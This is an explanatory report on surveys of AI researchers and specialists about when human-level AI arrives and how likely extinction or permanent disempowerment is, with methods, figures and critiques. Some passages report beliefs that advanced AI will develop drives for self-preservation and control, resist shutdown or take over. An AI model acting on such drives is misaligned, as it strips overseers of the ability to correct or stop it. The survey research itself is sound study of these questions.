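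AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, instead writes to every author it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues, whatever they think about human-level AI. Its 2016 survey and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) both used NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 the project added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

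The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of HLMI and of FAOL. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL means that they can do the same for every occupation.

| Round | People contacted | Response rate | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
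| 2023 | about 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Press accounts often give 2059 as the 2022 round's date for HLMI. AI Impacts originally published that figure, but later changes to its code and data cleaning moved the date by a year.

Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that 2,052 people replied and that the analysis excluded those AI Impacts had invited by mistake.

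Grace describes the surveys' precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), which she wrote to answer critics. The invitation to the 2023 survey described its topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, and people who did not reply got several reminders. Before the survey went out, volunteers worked through the questions aloud so the team could hear how people interpreted them.

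The survey has more questions than anyone would be willing to answer, so most of them go to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. In 2023, an average of 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Some critics have mistaken the small number of answers to a given question for a sign that most people skipped it. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test two wordings of the same question on comparable groups. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible.

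### From individual answers to a single year

Each respondent to the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and did not have to name a single date such as 2047. Half of them were given fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and supplied a number of years for each. The other half were given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers set the curve's shape, and a computer searches for the pair that brings it closest to the three answers. All such curves start at zero and climb towards 100 percent, so they can only roughly represent the views of someone who thinks HLMI may never come.

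Write *F*₁(*t*) for the first respondent's fitted probability that HLMI is feasible within *t* years, *F*₂(*t*) for the second's, and so on up to the last of *N* respondents. The group's forecast is the plain average,

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

and the headline year is the one in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 percent. Suppose that three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 percent. Their joint forecast is 50 percent by 2047, although the first is nearly certain that it will have arrived and the third nearly certain that it won't.

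The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The two earlier surveys had found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate forecasts and weight both equally, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

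The choice of average also matters. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found that replacing the gamma curve with more flexible ones made little difference. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers on the view that the two questions ask about much the same thing. These changes gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. AI Impacts' original method gives a 20 percent chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80 percent chance by 2110. If the two questions do ask about the same event, it is hard to justify quoting the HLMI year of 2047 without the FAOL year of 2116.

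Comparisons between rounds are more reliable because the method has hardly changed. The expected date of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. Adding four venues does not seem to explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion. The wording does not seem to explain it either, because even the respondents who saw fixed dates in 2023 expected a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

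Researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less than their general forecast. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, most of which respondents expected machines to manage within ten years. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 tasks they moved later. Perhaps respondents saw the new chatbots as evidence about distant possibilities more than about the next few years. They may also have been responding to a change of mood.

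By the December 2024 round, the expected wait for HLMI had fallen to 18 years, from 45 in 2016.

### Why occupations take decades longer than tasks

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, although the two definitions describe nearly the same thing.

Confusion between feasibility and adoption probably accounts for part of it. The question tells respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, states that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists make this mistake, some of the researchers who spent a quarter of an hour on the survey probably did too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023),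 a commentary on the results, suggested a related explanation, that respondents expect people to keep machines out of at least one job.

The respondents' own examples fit less well with another possibility, that the word "occupations" makes people think of physical work. Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56).

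The questions also carry different assumptions. Respondents answer the HLMI question on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question has no such instruction. A fairly modest fear of disruption could in principle move the date a long way. Suppose that respondents saw a 37.5 percent chance of a disaster that would stop AI research for good. They would then reach 50 percent for FAOL only in the year when the HLMI forecast, which ignores such disasters, reached 80 percent, because

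0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50.

In 2023 that year was 2110, very close to the 2116 that respondents gave for FAOL. But the earlier part of the forecast does not fit. On the same assumption, the chance of FAOL would reach 20 percent before 2047, while the survey put it at 2051. Respondents would also have to be very pessimistic about science in general. The calculation is more useful for showing how flat these curves are in later decades. When a forecast takes more than sixty years to climb from 50 to 80 percent, a small change of opinion can move the headline date by decades. This is partly why the 48-year drop in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 looks dramatic.

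A last, more mundane possible explanation is that earlier questions influence the FAOL answers. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may remind them of difficulties that thinking about "every task" does not. Grace and colleagues list this explanation among others but have not tested which is right.

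Anyone who turns a conditional p(doom) into an unconditional one has to choose between the two forecasts. The chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050 is above half in the 2023 HLMI forecast and well under half in the FAOL forecast.

### The five percent figure

The survey's most famous number, a median probability of 5 percent for the worst outcome, dates from 2016. Respondents in that round divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace's first paper on the surveys, gives the median answers as 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent. They add up to only 80 percent because each median was calculated separately. The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent again in 2022 and 2023.

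The phrase "extremely bad" is vague, so in 2022 AI Impacts added two questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", one on "future AI advances" and the other on "human inability to control" advanced AI. Only about 150 people answered each version that year. The 2023 survey added a third version, on AI advances "within the next 100 years", and many more people answered each version.

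| Cause in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The famous number therefore comes from the first and broadest question. The question about loss of control, which is closest to rogue AI, had a median answer of 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023.

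In the 2024 round, the median answer to the first question rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Portfolio also reports a mean of 18.2 percent for all three versions combined, from 1,489 respondents. Of these respondents, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

The median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, which suggests that researchers' views changed much less than the median implies. The median probably jumped because people answer in round numbers. Many say 5 or 10 percent and hardly anyone says 7, so the median stays at 5 until half of the respondents answer 10 or more, and then it moves straight to 10. Across the four questions of 2023 that touched on extinction, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. The share was already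 close to half, so a small shift in answers was enough to double the median.

Very few of the researchers polled are confident that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will turn out badly. In 2023, more than two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

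### How people repeat it

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) recounts that when the 2023 results came out, headlines said researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out the second half of the question, which was about disempowerment. Grace accepts that this simplification can mislead. She thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind, because several described other disasters in their written comments. Nobody can recover a figure for extinction alone from these answers.

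TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes a newer figure with the same omission. In it, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 10 percent is right for 2024, but the question also covered outcomes in which machines take permanent control and leave everyone alive.

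Another common mistake is to call the 5 percent an average. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" in 2023 was 5 percent, but that was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high. A reader who compared that figure with the 2024 mean of 18.3 percent would think researchers' estimates had nearly quadrupled. An accurate summary of the newest figure is that half of the AI researchers who answered in December 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

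### Who replied

Of the people AI Impacts contacted for its surveys, about 85 percent did not take part in 2023 and about 90 percent did not in 2024. If worried researchers are more likely to take part, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

Grace's first reply is that the response rate is normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which found an expected response rate of around 10 percent for those with more than 20,000 invitations. This is true, but surveys with normal response rates can still be biased. Her evidence about the respondents is stronger. People who worry about AI professionally would presumably say that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines is a particular interest of theirs, and only 10.3 percent of respondents did. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment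 was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. So the most engaged researchers did not produce the 5 percent figure, even if they were overrepresented.

Few people left the survey when they saw the questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but Grace thinks most of them had gone before the third page, where the word "extinction" first appears.

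In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Korzekwa and his co-authors report that most groups responded at similar rates, with some exceptions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond. They expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would make the published results too reassuring.

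People may also refuse because they think the whole subject is a distraction, and they would mostly have given low answers. From a tiny informal poll, Grace estimates that at most about a tenth of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. One can work out what that would do to the median. Of every 100 people contacted in 2023, 15 replied and 85 did not, so a tenth of the latter is 8.5 people. Suppose that all of them would have answered zero and that everyone else resembles the respondents. The median for all 100 people would then lie at the 45th percentile of the published answers, since

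(50 − 8.5) / 91.5 ≈ 0.45.

According to Grace, the 45th percentile in 2023 was still 5 percent, so the old median of 5 percent would survive if response bias had shifted the result by five percentile points. The new median of 10 percent probably would not, because only 51 percent of respondents in 2024 gave 10 percent or more, which puts the 45th percentile below 10. A small response bias could therefore account for the median of 10 percent, while a median of at least 5 percent is much harder to explain that way. Both results still depend on the majority who did not respond, whose answers are unknown, being similar to those who did.

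Some critics suspect that AI Impacts attracts sympathetic respondents because it belongs to a community that worries about AI risk. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with no logo. The combinations drew similar response rates of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

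### What the questions suggest to people

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 questionnaire. He objected that many of its questions came from the point of view of people who fear an existential catastrophe. He also pointed out that some required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher believes.

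He is right that the question on "extremely bad" outcomes includes that assumption. The three questions on extinction or disempowerment do not, and their medians were the same or higher. A respondent who thought HLMI impossible could answer zero. His broader complaint, that repeated questions about catastrophe may make it seem more plausible, is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts did ask half of the respondents about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction, though this would only reduce the effect.

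Questions about researchers' concerns give a different impression. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These results are compatible with a median of 10 percent, since someone can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about harms that are nearly certain. But they suggest that many respondents had no probability of extinction in mind until the survey asked for one.

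People who aren't used to very small probabilities may also write 5 percent when they mean "hardly any". The 2022 forecasting tournament's organisers found that one group gave extinction a probability nearly a million times lower when they first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this effect explains her results. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many respondents gave 10 or 50 percent, and finds it difficult to believe that they all meant something tiny. Her argument works well against the idea that the true median is one in a million, but less well against the idea that someone who said 5 might have settled on 1 after some thought.

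### Answers that contradict each other

The question about loss of control had the higher median in both 2022 and 2023, although it covers only some of the disasters that AI advances could cause. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version, but random assignment should have made the two groups' views similar.

Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to, because the details help them picture it. The 
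phrase "human inability to control" AI is more specific than "future AI advances" because it includes how the disaster would come about. Respondents also tend to answer in round numbers, which exaggerates the difference between the medians. The means, 19.4 and 16.2 percent, are closer together.

The question with a time limit had the same median as the question without one. Respondents may have thought that nearly all of the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the dates.

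AI Impacts prefers to derive a minimum from the inconsistent answers. If half of one group puts the risk within a century at 5 percent or more, and half of another group says the same about loss of control, then half of all researchers should put the risk of any kind of AI catastrophe, at any time, at 5 percent or more. This is why Grace describes the result as "at least 5 percent" rather than giving a precise estimate. The logic is sound if the higher answers are reliable, but a sceptic could equally say that vivid wording pushed those answers up and that the lower ones are closer to what respondents believe.

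Grace writes that researchers' predictions differ so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, and that the numbers are best treated as rough estimates. She values them partly because they correct the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The surveys refute that claim even if worried researchers were more likely to respond, since more than a thousand researchers in the 2023 round alone gave a probability of at least 10 percent to one of the catastrophic outcomes.

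### The companies and models the surveys miss

The surveys find researchers through their publications. Portfolio reports that, according to the 2024 survey, employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These employees see new systems first. They may have financial reasons to play down the danger, or may have joined a company because they took the danger seriously, so it isn't obvious how their absence skews the results. When AI Impacts compared respondents in industry and academia in 2023, both groups had medians of at least 5 percent, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most capable models.

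Another limitation is that everyone in the newest round replied before developers released any of the models of 2025 and 2026. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the only earlier period with comparable news, the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the median risk stayed at 5 percent. If researchers reacted the same way again, their timelines today would be considerably shorter and their estimates of the danger similar.

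A small poll from October 2026 fits that guess but can't confirm it. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much easier standard to meet than HLMI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026), more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, slightly below the 51 percent in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024.

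## Why groups of experts give different answers

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent. In two surveys of AI risk specialists, the medians were 25 and 30 percent. But when University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3 percent named existential risk. These results differ partly because the pollsters asked different people and partly because they asked different questions.

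### Surveys of safety specialists

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more. The question did not mention AI, so the figures include other disasters. One respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

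Attendees also expected human-level AI much sooner than most researchers do. The median attendee gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. This is close to AI Impacts' definition of full automation of labour, which researchers in December 2024 did not expect until 2098. Some of the 65-year difference may come from the last tenth of jobs, which the attendees' definition does not require AI to do. But the attendees' date is also nine years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI, which must be able to do every task.

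Among the attendees, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was −0.25, so timing accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates.

An older survey dealt more directly with rogue AI. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question was how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40. The second was how likely the same loss was because of a lack of technical safety research, and the median answer was 20 percent. Both questions cover extinction as well as futures in which people survive but lose most of what they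 could have achieved.

Even these specialists disagreed, and their answers varied a lot by employer. On the question about AI systems' behaviour, the median answer was 70 percent among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 26 percent among those from OpenAI. In 2017 the survey's organiser had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unsolved technical problems, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58 percent) did.

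*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports much lower numbers from a similar survey in August 2020. The survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent, even though the question also covered misuse, which should have raised the answers. MIRI's staff were a smaller share of the respondents in 2020, but that explains only part of the difference, because the 2021 median was still 26 percent without MIRI and the people who named no employer. The 2020 survey also reached more organisations whose main concern is not advanced AI. And it gave respondents a list of answers to choose from, with fourteen below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.

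Selection alone could produce a median like the summit's. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Suppose that only people who see at least a 10 percent risk go to work on AI safety, and that their estimates are typical of that group. About half of them (26 out of 51) would give 25 percent or more, so their median would be about 25 percent, even if they knew nothing their colleagues didn't. The close match is partly luck, because the two surveys asked different questions. But specialists' higher estimates are not by themselves a sign that they have better evidence.

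One critic of the summit survey thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the attendees' answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that they had selected people who worry about existential risk, but thought many had answered before reading the memos. The critic's complaint was mainly about the attendees' priorities, on which the memos took a position. It is less persuasive as an explanation of the risk estimates, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

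### What AI researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the University College London survey. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and obtained 4,260 usable responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of answers, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use, 9.9 percent for misuse, 8.8 percent for misinformation and 7.1 percent for the effect on jobs.

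The 3.4 percent leaves out some people who were worried about rogue AI. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). An answer could fall into several categories, so between 4 and 10.4 percent of answers touched on at least one of these four subjects. At the top of that range, such answers would be about as common as those about malicious use, the largest category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure of 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". She found that the share was similar in universities and in industry.

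Critics of the study have focused on who replied. Its stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but only 4.3 percent of those invited gave usable responses. Katja Grace of AI Impacts objects that the team does not seem to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure bias from non-response. Her criticism is fair, but such bias probably doesn't explain why her own survey's results differ so much from the study's. Both surveys drew on authors of AI papers, and nothing suggests that people worried about extinction were especially likely to ignore University College London's invitation.

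The difference in the questions matters more. When people name their greatest worry, they show which risk they rank first, but not how likely they think the others are. If every respondent saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance that AI would fill politics with lies, all of them could reasonably have written "misinformation". The share naming existential risk would then have been zero.

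A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about misinformation, because people don't rank dangers by expected deaths alone. By that measure, a 10 percent chance of extinction equals about 800 million deaths, and misinformation could hardly rank above it. People also worry about what is close, what they have seen happen and what their own work contributes to. They may not mean the 10 percent very literally either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A researcher who says 10 percent because they can't rule catastrophe out might not worry much about it.

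The summit's attendees show that even people with high estimates can have other priorities. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), they leaned slightly towards less effort to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI (an average of −0.14) and favoured more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). The question was about where additional effort was needed, so an attendee could think misaligned AI was the greatest danger and still believe enough people were already working on it.

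O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities, arguing that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. Their survey gives a better picture of what researchers are thinking about, but it can't replace a probability question, because someone who writes "misinformation" could put the chance of extinction at zero or 20 percent.

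Researchers may differ about the risk partly because they disagree about whether AGI is coming. In the survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5 percent of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. But those who agreed were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

### Tools and agents

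*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

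Field asked how strongly respondents agreed with nine statements drawn from objections AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. Their answers tended to fall into two groups of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

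The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
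| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups nearly agree that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they disagree much more about whether people could still switch it off. This suggests that the dispute is more about human control than about what AI systems will try to do. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably represents only seven people and should be read with caution.

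Many respondents held parts of both views, which Field identified from correlations between answers. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These respondents may think the risks are exaggerated but still serious.

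Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. About a third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 58 percent for scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63 percent for instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on). It was 77 percent for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

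Those who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Only 15 percent of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Some of this gap comes from the safety researchers, who presumably knew the term and whose average was too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, the 15 percent would rise to a little over 20. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

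### Whether knowledge raises concern

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, the specialists' higher estimates deserve extra weight. But his survey measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so concern could also lead people to learn about the research. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think AGI is a century away. Or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same friends and colleagues.

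Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of whether people understand the ideas. About 51 percent of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, which is the main claim of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew the term. Respondents were often unfamiliar with specialised terms from their own field too. For example, 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

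Field ran a small experiment that tests cause and effect more directly. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the theory that knowledge raises concern, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people, or about 22 per text, reached the follow-up questions.

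AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey also doesn't support the theory. Researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole sample. The median could hide a modest difference, but probably not a large one.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

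Before Soares spoke, the median answer was already in the 40 to 60 percent band, and 93 percent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. The talk attracted people who were already worried, so their estimates aren't a reliable guide to what Harvard or the public thinks.

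Afterwards the median was in the 60 to 80 percent band, which makes the change look larger than it was, because the bands are wide and 61 percent of people stayed in the same one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The largest increases were among people who knew least about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
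| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So hearing the arguments can raise concern, at least for an evening. Some of the increase may also reflect social pressure, since people had just listened to a speaker who clearly wanted higher estimates. There was also no comparison group. Only two of the self-described experts changed their minds, too few to show that experts become less worried.

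Before the event, attendees' familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with their estimates. If exposure had a large and lasting effect, people who already knew a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. This evidence isn't decisive, because the audience was self-selected. If some people came because they were afraid and others because they knew the subject, the audience would include few people who were neither, which could hide a link between knowledge and fear that exists in the wider population.

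### Who joins the field

The 2021 survey provides stronger evidence that knowledge doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Respondents from MIRI and OpenAI all worked on long-term AI risk and presumably knew the main arguments well, but the two groups' medians were 44 points apart, although the MIRI group was very small. The gap seems better explained by whom each organisation attracts and what colleagues persuade one another of than by how much they had read. Few people who thought the risk was 1 percent, for example, would want to work at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute.

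Social pressure can also change the estimates people give. One participant in the 2020 survey later recalled feeling odd about answering 65 percent when reputable colleagues would probably say 10, but gave the higher figure anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. In two conversations with people who seemed likely to find high figures off-putting, the same participant had given unusually low probabilities of advanced AI within ten years.

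People may go into AI safety because they examined the arguments and found them good, just as people who study earthquakes tend to think earthquakes are worth preparing for. This selection doesn't make the specialists wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had started with no opinion. A study that followed researchers from before they first encountered the arguments could separate the effects of reading, prior concern and the people around them much better than a single survey can.

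The same problem affects researchers who build AI. Kestin and Soares point out that career selection could push their estimates down, since people who think a technology may kill everyone are less likely to spend their lives developing it. So the 10 percent median among AI researchers isn't a neutral baseline for measuring the specialists' bias. Superforecasters are less exposed to either kind of selection because organisers choose them for their record on other subjects. In the 2022 tournament, their median for AI extinction by 2100 was about an eighth of the experts'.

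## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Poll respondents usually answer once, alone, and without having to explain their answers. Participants in forecasting tournaments and expert panels write down their reasons, read other people's, and revise their numbers over weeks or months, and in a tournament they can earn money for good forecasts. If experts and superforecasters disagree about AI mainly because each group has missed something the other knows, this process should bring their estimates closer, but so far the estimates have barely moved.

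### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk.

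Forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes in 2022. As a partial solution, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, a skill they call "intersubjective" accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes this as a test of whether the skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The organisers can check that only as the outcomes for 2024, 2030 and 2050 become known.

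The table shows median probabilities for the period to 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' report on a follow-up study.

| Group | Catastrophe, any cause | Extinction, any cause | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (AI experts in the last two columns) | 20% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
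| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 2.13% | 0.38% |

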